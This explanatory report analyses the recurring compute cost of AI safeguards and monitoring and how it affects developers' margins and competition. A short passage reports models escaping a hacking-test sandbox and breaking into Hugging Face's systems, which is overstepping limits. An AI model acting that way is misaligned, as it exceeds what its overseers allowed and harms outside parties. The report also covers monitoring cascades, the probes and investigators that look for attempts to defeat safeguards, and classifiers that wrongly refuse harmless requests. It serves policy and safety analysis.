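# Do recurring safety compute costs put careful AI developers at a competitive disadvantage?

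## What are recurring safety compute costs, and why might they matter for competition?

Recurring safety compute costs are what an AI developer spends on computing power, or compute, to run safeguards each time its model answers a query. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell access to large language models, which produce text and code in response to users' requests. Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, takes time on expensive chips. Many developers also run smaller models alongside the main one to catch requests for help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These smaller models also use chip time for every query they check.

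Safety overhead is the extra compute that goes to safeguards, as a percentage of the compute that produces the answers they cover. A developer's total safety cost also depends on the covered share, which is the fraction of its inference that a safeguard applies to. An expensive check on a tenth of inference can cost less overall than a modest check on all of it. When one developer runs a safeguard and a rival does not, the difference in their cost per query is a cost gap. Whether such gaps put the more careful developer at a disadvantage depends on prices and customers as much as on engineering.

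### The path of a guarded query

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a bacterial culture. Most people who ask this are students or laboratory staff, but the subject is close to one that developers restrict. A classifier, a model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful, processes the question first. The compute it uses depends on its size and on how many tokens (fragments of words) it handles. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimates the compute overhead of one Anthropic system by counting those tokens, using averages from 1,000 real exchanges on Claude.ai. The system's input classifier processes the whole prompt and outputs a single token as its label. A second classifier processes the whole answer and outputs a numerical score instead of tokens. Classifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding produce many more tokens and so use more compute.

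A probe is a kind of check that uses less compute and can run while the main model writes its answer. It is a small classifier that takes the main model's internal activity as input, so it reuses calculations the model has to do anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes detectors of this sort on two of the three models in that family. When the internal activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

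Some exchanges then go to a larger reviewing model. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks only whether each conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner" compares the content with OpenAI's detailed list of threats and blocks anything above the allowed threshold. The classifier would probably flag the question about the bacterial culture, and the reasoner would probably then allow it. The user would get an ordinary answer, and OpenAI would have paid for two checks in addition to the answer itself.

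In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, a cheap check screens every exchange and more expensive ones handle only what it flags. The first check can still account for most of the total cost because it runs on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for one of Anthropic's cascades. The second-stage model cost about three times as much to run as the first, but only around 10% of traffic reached it, so the first stage made up about 77% of the total. The researchers therefore put a probe in the first position.

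Developers also have some choice over their overhead and can change it over time, so a single figure for a developer applies only to when it was measured. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's cascade for its Gemini models, in which a probe with two thresholds passes some exchanges to a more expensive language model. Moving the thresholds changes how many exchanges the expensive model handles. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company often launches a model with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of reviewing compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are.

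### Other costs of safety

Much of what developers spend on safety does not grow with the number of queries. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) on automated attempts to break its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on that model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. For pricing purposes, these costs and the cost of safety training are one-off, because the developer pays the same whether the model then answers a million queries or a trillion. OpenAI also keeps its automated attacks running after release, but that spending depends on time and the discovery of new attacks rather than on sales.

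Internal monitoring is a recurring cost, but it grows with research activity rather than customer use, so for pricing purposes it is more like a development cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring cascade that looks for unauthorised behaviour in the company's own training runs and tests, using roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors.

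Then there are costs that are not compute at all, and a customer may notice these sooner than a small difference in price:

- **Wrongly refused requests.** Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some requests that are probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model.
- **Delay and interruption.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks on its Astra model can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks that have no obvious link to cybersecurity.
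- **Data storage.** Some misuse shows up only across many requests, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains, so the company keeps usage data for its most capable models. WinBuzzer (2026) gives the period for Fable 5 as 30 days. A business that has promised its own clients not to store their data may find that harder to accept than a higher price.
- **Postponed releases.** OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

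AI researchers often call all of these costs the alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety research, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (behaves as intended), compared with building an unaligned one. This definition includes developer time and lost performance as well as compute. Such breadth is a problem because evidence that over-cautious refusals drive customers away is of little use for estimating the effect of a few per cent of extra compute, and vice versa.

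### Why a cost per query affects prices differently

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more query. Money already spent on safety testing stays the same however many queries a developer serves, so it doesn't change which price earns the most. A safeguard that runs on every query raises marginal cost, so each query sold at the old price earns less. The developer then has to choose between charging more, and losing some business, and accepting a lower gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Economists call the part of a cost increase that reaches customers as a higher price the pass-through. With full pass-through, the developer earns as much per query as before but becomes more expensive relative to its rivals. If it keeps its price instead, it absorbs the whole increase.

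*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a related case in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. A fee per token raises those firms' production costs, so they produce less, while a flat subscription fee leaves their output unchanged. A tax on each unit sold and a lump-sum tax differ in the same way. A cost gap might matter for competition because, in this model, a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and increases when its rivals' costs rise. Both effects are stronger when customers regard the products as close substitutes.

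Fixed costs can still determine whether a company enters the market or launches a model. They burden small developers more, because the same testing bill is spread over fewer queries. With a per-query check, the cost per query falls much less as usage grows. Users on a monthly plan pay nothing extra for one more query, so the developer has to cover the cost of these checks through a lower margin, a higher monthly fee or a tighter usage limit.

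### The worry and the replies to it

Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, distinguished "performance taxes" from development costs and delays to release in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra inference compute that a safer model needs to match a less safe one. A model that must always produce two answers and pick the better has a tax of 100%. Leike argued that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because being 10% more expensive than competitors could lose a developer many customers in the long run. The 10% figure was his judgement about the market rather than an estimate from sales data. He thought the danger was greatest for sales to software companies through an API (the interface by which one program calls another), where switching supplier is easy. His example was OpenAI's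 image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

More recent statements of the worry put more weight on harm to third parties. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, points out that many harms from AI fall on people outside the company, which weakens its incentive to pay for preventing them. The report adds that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result in a formal model. According to a UChicago News summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model shows that as more firms join a race to build human-level AI, each puts a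 larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) already treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and tries to measure its size.

These race models, however, are about who finishes first, and a cost per query affects competition differently. A safety review can delay a developer by months without raising its cost per answer, and the developer can run an expensive classifier on every answer without delaying anything. Evidence for the race models therefore supports the claim about recurring compute only indirectly, at best.

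One reply is that the cost is too small to affect competition. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the additional compute for its newer system at about 1%, which few customers would notice in a price. But Cunningham and colleagues, who built the system, write that the earlier version's 23% compute overhead, along with its refusal rate, limited how widely it could be deployed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of safer training data, makes the general point that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that add little complexity and sacrifice little capability.

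Another reply is that the benefits of safety work offset its cost. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from September 2024, argues that the tax could be negative, meaning that the aligned system is also more capable. Leike gave an example in which human evaluators preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained to follow instructions to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. But this gain came from training, and a filter against weapons requests doesn't improve answers to unrelated questions.

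A filter can still be worth its cost if it makes a sale possible. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. If the only realistic alternative is to keep a model off the general market, the overhead of safeguards is small compared with the revenue they make possible. This argument is weaker if a rival is willing to sell an equally capable model without the safeguards.

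Competition does not necessarily reduce safety spending. In Tsoy's model, competing firms that use the language model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because accidents raise their own costs. The provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's model covers training and data collection but leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does not establish how competition affects spending on recurring safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks, where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

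### Why pollution control is a useful comparison

Direct evidence on AI developers is recent, but economists have long studied a similar cost, which firms bear when they have to make their production cleaner. A scrubber, which washes pollutants out of a factory's exhaust, costs money to install and then uses energy and materials for as long as the factory runs. Its operating cost rises with the factory's output. It mainly benefits people downwind, while buyers of the factory's steel or electricity get the same product as before. Economists call what a firm spends to reduce harm to others its abatement cost. The cost of running a classifier against biological weapons fits this description well. Safeguards that protect the paying user, such as a monitor that stops an AI agent from deleting files, fit it less well, since customers may be willing to pay for them.

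The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also cites studies of whether trade competition caused a "race to the bottom" in pollution and labour standards.

The main difference is that the law in a particular place required most pollution-control spending, whereas much AI safety spending is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Two steel mills under the same rule both need scrubbers, so they are at a disadvantage mainly against mills elsewhere. But two AI developers in the same city can spend different amounts on safety, and the one that spends more can stop. Voluntary spending is also harder to study, because the developers that choose it may already have the healthiest margins or the most safety-conscious customers.

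With that difference in mind, we can use the research on regulated firms to test for three possible outcomes. The most direct is that firms that bear the cost lose market share to firms that do not. The second is that production or trade moves to places with weaker environmental rules because of those rules, which economists call the pollution haven effect. In AI, customers' queries could move to a less guarded provider without any company relocating. The third is innovation. The Porter hypothesis holds that regulation spurs firms to innovate (the weak form), possibly by enough to repay its cost (the strong form), in which case an early cost gap could shrink or even reverse.

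## How much compute do safeguards use?

In three estimates from early 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI put the compute used by their safeguards at 23.7%, up to 16% and roughly 20%. Each is a percentage of a different quantity, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more compute, and the 16% may even represent the heaviest use of the three.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

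The 23.7% figure dates from early 2025, when Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. The guarded system refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it into giving information about these weapons, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. An earlier prototype, with classifiers as large as the model they guarded, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial service.

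The newer system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could be noticeably larger or smaller. The figure is an average across all subjects, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. The overall increase was small partly because the researchers set fixed limits on false alarms for public collections of harmless prompts and chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within those limits.

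The 23.7% "inference overhead" is a ratio of prices, and the researchers did not measure chip time. The average exchange in their Claude.ai sample had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They used Anthropic's API prices for each model size to compare the cost of running that exchange through Sonnet and through the two Haiku classifiers. These prices presumably include a profit margin, so the result matches the compute ratio only if the margins on the two models were similar.

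Input made up 97% of the tokens in that average exchange, which raised the overhead percentage. Providers usually charge more for a token that a model writes than for one it reads, and these classifiers write almost nothing. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the average exchange costs as much as reading about 22,360 tokens with Sonnet, while the classifiers read 19,930 tokens with Haiku, a cheaper model. An overhead of 23.7% would then mean that Haiku's price per token was about 27% of Sonnet's.

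If a user types a 500-token question and gets a 2,000-token answer, the overhead falls to about 6% with the same classifiers and prices, because Sonnet's output accounts for most of the bill. A developer whose customers paste in long documents would therefore report a much higher percentage overhead than one whose customers ask short questions, even if both ran identical safeguards.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic saved by switching to smaller classifiers. Classifiers priced the same as Sonnet would have added about 89% to the cost of the average exchange. If they had also written out their reasoning before deciding, they would have added about 100%, based on the reasoning lengths the researchers recorded for classifiers that do this.

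### OpenAI's safety reasoning

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. An internal model called Safety Reasoner does this work by checking content against a written policy, much as the reviewing model in GPT-5.6 does. For image generation and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, the model checks each output step by step and can block it before it is finished.

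The main benefit of the extra compute is flexibility. OpenAI can change what Safety Reasoner blocks by rewriting the policy, whereas a traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and needs retraining when the policy changes. The extra compute does not always improve accuracy. OpenAI found that traditional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the downloadable version of Safety Reasoner. It also described that version as too demanding to run easily on all of a platform's content, which is why OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reviews.

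The 16% is the top of a range, and OpenAI did not name the launches it came from. OpenAI often applies its strictest policies at launch, so the share was probably lower in normal operation. The figure also covers only safety reasoning, so it may leave out compute used by the small classifiers that run first.

The larger problem is that OpenAI did not define "total compute". It could mean all the compute the company used to serve the new product, or also include other work, such as training.

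### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

The 20% figure is for a system that checks whether a model is doing things nobody authorised, whereas Anthropic's classifiers look for people misusing a model. In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which the company's safety rules require stronger protections.

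OpenAI had already been monitoring the work it considered riskiest. On 18 August OpenAI described a broader system that works in stages:

1. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. When they pick up something worrying, they pass it to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and use more compute as a case moves up. The investigators examine the model's use of tools, any reasoning they can see and the whole sequence of events. They look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
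3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI extended it to all inference in which Astra uses tools.

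OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, which counts as inference, and the training software then adjusts the model according to how well the attempts went. The 20% is relative to the compute used for the attempts. Adjusting the model also takes compute, so monitoring accounts for a smaller percentage of the training run as a whole.

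*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, from The Next Web, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. Astra was not yet on sale at that point.

OpenAI released Astra with misalignment monitoring on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring covers all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment and was added "with significant compute cost". The external system resembles the internal one. According to a description OpenAI gave two days before the release, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then get a chance to review the action before the task continues, while for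 API customers the task stops.

The monitoring appears to have continued since then. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers in the internal system: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. It also covered safeguards for external use of Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again listed protection against misalignment as one of the company's measures for external deployment.

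So a cost that began as research spending now also arises when customers use Astra with tools. The September overview gives no percentage for this cost. Applying the 20% figure to it would be a guess, because customers' tasks differ from training runs and OpenAI's own estimate varied widely between workloads. The spokesperson's statement to The Register was about internal research, so it doesn't show who pays for the safeguards when customers use Astra.

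### Converting one percentage into another

The 16% is a share of total compute, including the safeguards themselves, while the 20% is the ratio of monitoring compute to the model's own inference compute. If the total includes only answers and the safety reasoning about them, then out of every 100 units of compute, 16 go to safety reasoning and 84 to answers. That is an overhead of 16/84, or 19%, so OpenAI's two figures describe almost the same overhead. In general, a share *s* of the total corresponds to an overhead of *s* / (1 − *s*).

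The overhead would be higher if "total compute" also included other uses, such as training. If those took 40 of the 100 units, only 44 would be left for answers, and the overhead would be 36%.

The overhead is also higher if Safety Reasoner reviewed only some of the answers. Suppose total compute consists of 16 units for Safety Reasoner and 84 for producing answers, and Safety Reasoner reviewed a quarter of the answers, measured by the compute that produced them. It would then have used 16 units to review answers that took 21 units to produce, an overhead of 76% on the answers it reviewed. As long as total compute includes all the answers in question, 19% is the lowest overhead that a 16% share can represent.

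| Safeguard | Published figure | Percentage of what | As safety overhead | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against chemical weapons (Sharma and colleagues) | 23.7% | Cost of running the main model, at API prices | 23.7%, if prices track compute | Every exchange, using average Claude.ai traffic |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI) | Up to 16% | "Total compute", undefined | At least 19% at the top of the range | Some product launches |
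| Monitoring for unauthorised behaviour (OpenAI) | Roughly 20% | Inference compute under monitoring | Roughly 20% | Training and evaluations with tools, and Astra inference with tools |

Even if these overheads were measured against the same base, they wouldn't show which company uses more compute on safeguards, because the total also depends on how much of each company's compute the safeguards cover. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate a company-wide figure from the 20%. The 23.7% was an estimate for average traffic, and Sharma and colleagues did not report how much compute Anthropic actually used on safeguards across its products.

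Overheads also add up when several safeguards cover the same query. A long coding task on Astra uses compute for both misuse checks and monitoring of the model's own behaviour. OpenAI didn't give a percentage for either in its launch posts, so the combined overhead could be well above or below 20%.

### Why the size of the main model matters

A percentage can also fall even if the safeguard stays the same. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers of several sizes within one family of Anthropic models. Running the four smaller ones took about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as running the largest model in the family. These numbers are approximate because Anthropic keeps the largest model's details confidential for commercial reasons.

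The classifier that adds 9% to compute when it guards the largest model would add 36% if it guarded the next model down, which needs a quarter as much compute. The classifier would use the same amount of compute to read the same text in both cases, but the percentage would be higher because the smaller model itself uses less.

This makes percentages a poor measure of progress over time. A developer that keeps its classifier and launches a main model that uses four times as much compute can report a quarter of the old percentage overhead without making its safeguards more efficient. A developer that specialises in small models that need little compute will report a high percentage for the same protection.

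However, a developer may want to replace the old classifier with a larger one. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently better at catching attacks. A more capable main model can also do more harm if a safeguard fails, which is another reason to use a better classifier. If the classifier grows in proportion to the main model, it adds the same percentage of compute as before.

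### Why agents cost more to monitor

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the results. Its monitor often needs the history as well as the latest step. For example, the same command to delete a folder may be what the user asked for fifty messages earlier or a serious breach of instructions.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for what it costs to monitor one task from start to finish. In words, it is:

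cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written per judgement, summed over all checks × judgements per check)

The number of tokens the monitor reads depends on how much of the history it reads each time and how often. If it reads each new message once, checking a task that is twice as long requires reading twice as many tokens. But if it rereads everything so far after each new message, it reads the first message, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. For *N* messages of equal length, that adds up to *N*(*N* + 1)/2 messages, which grows roughly with the square of *N*.

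One example in the benchmark has 72 messages. If they were all the same length, a monitor that reread the history after each one would read the equivalent of 2,628 messages instead of 72. For a task twice as long, the total would be 10,440, almost four times as many. If an agent produced a million tokens over 1,000 equal steps, a monitor that reread everything after each step would process about 500 million tokens.

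Pramod and colleagues point out that the growth is usually less steep in practice, because monitors often check only some messages, such as those in which the agent acts. In the 72-message example, a monitor that reread the history after every sixth message would read the equivalent of 468 messages, less than a fifth of what it would read if it did so after every message. However, it may detect a problem several steps late.

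The agent also processes the conversation so far at each step. If the agent and its monitor both processed the whole history from scratch each time, the compute used by each would grow with the square of the history's length, and the percentage overhead would stay roughly level. Developers can avoid much of this work through caching, which means storing the calculations for earlier text and reusing them. If the agent uses caching and the monitor does not, the percentage overhead rises with the length of the task. A monitor that adds each new message to the end of an unchanged history could use caching too, but one that rearranges or summarises the history at each step would lose much of the benefit.

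A monitor's output can affect its cost as much as its input does. Pramod and colleagues estimate that monitors that reason at length before giving a score write ten to a hundred times as many tokens. Some monitors in the benchmark also averaged five separate judgements at each check, which multiplied the output cost by five. Prices per token also differ by roughly a factor of ten between large and small models.

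The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives an idea of what a thorough investigation costs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens. It spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, or about $300 per transcript, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). This also covered work on other evidence, including some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. No developer would spend this much on routine monitoring, but the expense helps explain why OpenAI's system reserves its most expensive investigators for cases that cheaper checks have flagged.

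### Other developers

Two companies' figures are a weak guide to the rest of the industry. Google has described the design of its Gemini cascade, but the design alone doesn't determine the overhead.

Meta has released a guard model called Llama Guard 4, and the Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has released one called Qwen3Guard. Pramod and colleagues describe them as classifiers that read a policy and label text as safe or unsafe. Anyone who runs one can measure its compute and compare it with that of the main model. This doesn't give the overhead of Meta's or Alibaba's services, because the releases don't show how much of each company's own traffic passes through its guard model.

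An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no single figure for safeguard compute. Each company that hosts the model decides which checks to use, so the overhead may be substantial on the developer's own service and zero on a host that uses no checks. This applies to Chinese developers such as Alibaba, whose Qwen models other companies can host.

The estimates from Anthropic and OpenAI do not apply to xAI or to Chinese developers' own services either. Comparing the companies properly would require each one to disclose both its safety overhead and its covered share.

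## When would the overhead reduce margins or market share?

A 20% safety overhead doesn't lower a developer's gross margin by 20 points, because it is a percentage of serving compute, which takes up only part of revenue. Let *s* be the cost of serving compute as a share of revenue, σ the safety overhead and φ the covered share. If the developer keeps its prices and sells as much as before, its gross margin falls by

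σ × φ × *s*

If a developer spends half its revenue on serving compute and runs a safeguard with a 10% overhead on 40% of that compute, its margin falls by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 40% is a share of compute rather than queries, so a safeguard on long agent tasks can cover few requests and still apply to most of the compute bill.

### OpenAI's margin

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. This puts *s*, the share of revenue spent on serving compute, at two-thirds. A new 20% overhead on all of that compute would have cost $0.8 billion, or about 13 percentage points of margin, and a 1% overhead would have cost $40 million, or about 0.7 points.

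Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's gross margin from press reports and statements by OpenAI staff, since OpenAI had published no accounts. Their 90% confidence interval is 25% to 45%. Across that range, a 20% overhead on the full cost of revenue would lower the margin by 11 to 15 percentage points.

Gross profit helps pay for the next model. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, by the same estimate. The $2 billion of gross profit from the GPT-5 period would cover 40% of a bill that size, but the $1.2 billion remaining after the extra overhead would cover 24%.

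The calculations above count the safeguard as a new cost, but OpenAI was already running safeguards in 2025, so the $4 billion probably includes some of their cost. If safeguards added 20% to the cost of generating answers, the answers cost $3.33 billion and the safeguards $0.67 billion. Switching the safeguards off would then have raised the margin by 11 percentage points.

The result also depends on whether free users count. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to free users. The Information, a technology news site, reported the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users only. That share rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. The same 20% overhead on paying users' queries would have lowered it by 13 percentage points at the start of that period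 but only 6 at the end, because running the models took a smaller share of revenue.

### Anthropic's margin

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion, based on the unaudited interim accounts. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, or 58% of revenue. That share was 48% in the second quarter.

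These percentages are upper limits on *s* because they include the cost of training new models, which a customer-facing safeguard does not increase.

| Developer and period | Compute as a share of revenue | Margin lost to a 20% overhead on everything | Margin lost to a 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August to December 2025, all users | 67% | 13 points | 0.7 points |
| OpenAI, October 2025, paying users only | 30% | 6 points | 0.3 points |
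| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026, training included | 48% | At most 10 points | At most 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, training included | 58% | At most 12 points | At most 0.6 points |

Anthropic's true *s* may be well below 58%. *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites an internal forecast from early 2026 that put the year's training costs above $12 billion and inference for paying users near $7 billion. If the third-quarter bill split in the same proportions, serving paying users took about 21% of revenue, and a 20% overhead would reduce Anthropic's margin by about 4 percentage points. However, Anthropic spent almost the whole forecast total in nine months, so the forecast is out of date, and the split may have changed too.

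PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, estimated before the filing that Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin was approximately 44%. That now looks too low, because even if all of that quarter's compute had been used to serve customers, 52% of revenue would have been left after paying for it. Other direct costs could explain the difference, but they would have to be large.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% after research and salaries, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion. Adding 20% to the entire compute bill would cost $2 billion and reduce the margin to about 3%, while adding 1% would cost at most $99 million. For comparison, price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million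 between the second and third quarters. A 1% overhead would therefore be hard to notice in Anthropic's results, but a 20% overhead could be one of the larger items, depending on how much inference it covered.

OpenAI's latest figures are less useful for this calculation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss includes research spending, so *s* can't be calculated from it. If OpenAI still spent two-thirds of revenue on serving, a further 20% overhead on that spending would add about $1.3 billion to the quarterly loss.

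The two companies also count revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the provider's cut as a marketing expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's method makes *s* look smaller, but probably not by much. 刘's article puts Anthropic's 2025 distribution fees to Amazon and Google at about $351 million. Subtracting them from that year's $4.6 billion of revenue would have raised *s* by about 8%.

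### When one developer pays and its rivals don't

The margin formula assumes that the developer's sales stay the same. To see what happens when rivals respond, economists often start with the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price then settles at the level at which buyers will buy everything produced. The model is a fair first approximation for firms that commit to capacity years ahead, as Anthropic has done with roughly $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

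Suppose three firms sell the same product. The price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total they sell, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm picks the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell. For a firm with unit cost *c*₁ and rivals with unit costs *c*₂ and *c*₃, that quantity is

*q*₁ = (100 − 3*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) / 4

When all three firms have a cost of 40 per unit, each sells 15 units. Total sales are 45 units, so the price is 55, and each firm earns 15 per unit, or 225 in total.

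Now one firm adopts a safeguard that raises its unit cost by 10%, to 44. It cuts its sales to 12, each rival expands to 16, and the price rises only to 56. The careful firm's market share falls from 33% to 27% and its profit from 225 to 144, while each rival's profit rises to 256. If all three firms adopt the safeguard, each sells 14 units at a price of 58 and earns 196.

| Increase in unit cost | Careful firm's market share, if it pays alone | Its profit, if it pays alone | Each firm's profit, if all three pay |
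|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 225 | 225 |
| 1% | 32.7% | 216 | 222 |
| 10% | 27.3% | 144 | 196 |
| 20% | 20.9% | 81 | 169 |

If the firm's output stayed the same, a 10% cost increase would reduce its profit by 4 × 15 = 60. But if it alone pays the extra cost, it loses 81, because its rivals produce more and hold the price down. When all three firms pay, each loses only 29, because they all produce less and the price rises. A firm therefore loses about a third as much profit when its rivals bear the same cost.

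The size of the loss depends on how the cost gap compares with the profit on each unit. In this model, the share of its sales that the careful firm loses is

¾ × (cost gap / original profit per unit)

A gap of 4 against a profit of 15 per unit gives a 20% loss of sales, which matches the fall from 15 units to 12. If the original unit cost were 20 instead of 40, each firm would earn 20 per unit. A 10% cost increase would then create a gap of 2, and the careful firm would lose 7.5% of its sales and about 14% of its profit, compared with 20% and 36% before. A developer with low serving costs and high margins is therefore safer, because the same percentage overhead creates a smaller gap and there is more profit to absorb it.

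A cost gap matters more when there are more competitors. With nine firms at a unit cost of 40, the profit per unit is only 6, and if the careful firm's unit cost were 4 higher, its sales would fall by 60%.

In all these examples, the disadvantage depends on the difference between firms' costs. If a careful developer has a 20% overhead on all its inference and its rival has a 15% overhead, only the 5-point difference puts the careful developer at a disadvantage. Lower costs elsewhere can also outweigh the cost of safeguards. Google trains and serves its models on chips it designed, in its own data centres, which Sacra suggests can make inference cheaper. If a developer's compute costs 20% less than that of a rival with no safety overhead, the developer can add a 20% overhead and still pay 4% less per answer.

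### Close substitutes and distinctive products

Cournot's firms sell identical products and compete by choosing quantities. Joseph Bertrand pointed out that the result changes sharply if firms instead set prices and every buyer goes to the cheapest. With unit costs of 44 and 40, the lower-cost firm can charge just under 44 and take the whole market, and even a 1% cost gap would be enough. The careful firm might not lose much profit, however, because if both firms had unit costs of 40, competition would already have pushed the price down to 40.

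The closest AI equivalent to Bertrand's model is the hosting of open-weight models. Several companies can host Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and they all run the same model. A host that adds a classifier has higher costs but sells much the same answers. The match is still imperfect because hosts also compete on things other than price. For instance, Fireworks, a US host, offers Kimi K3 on American servers with no data retention.

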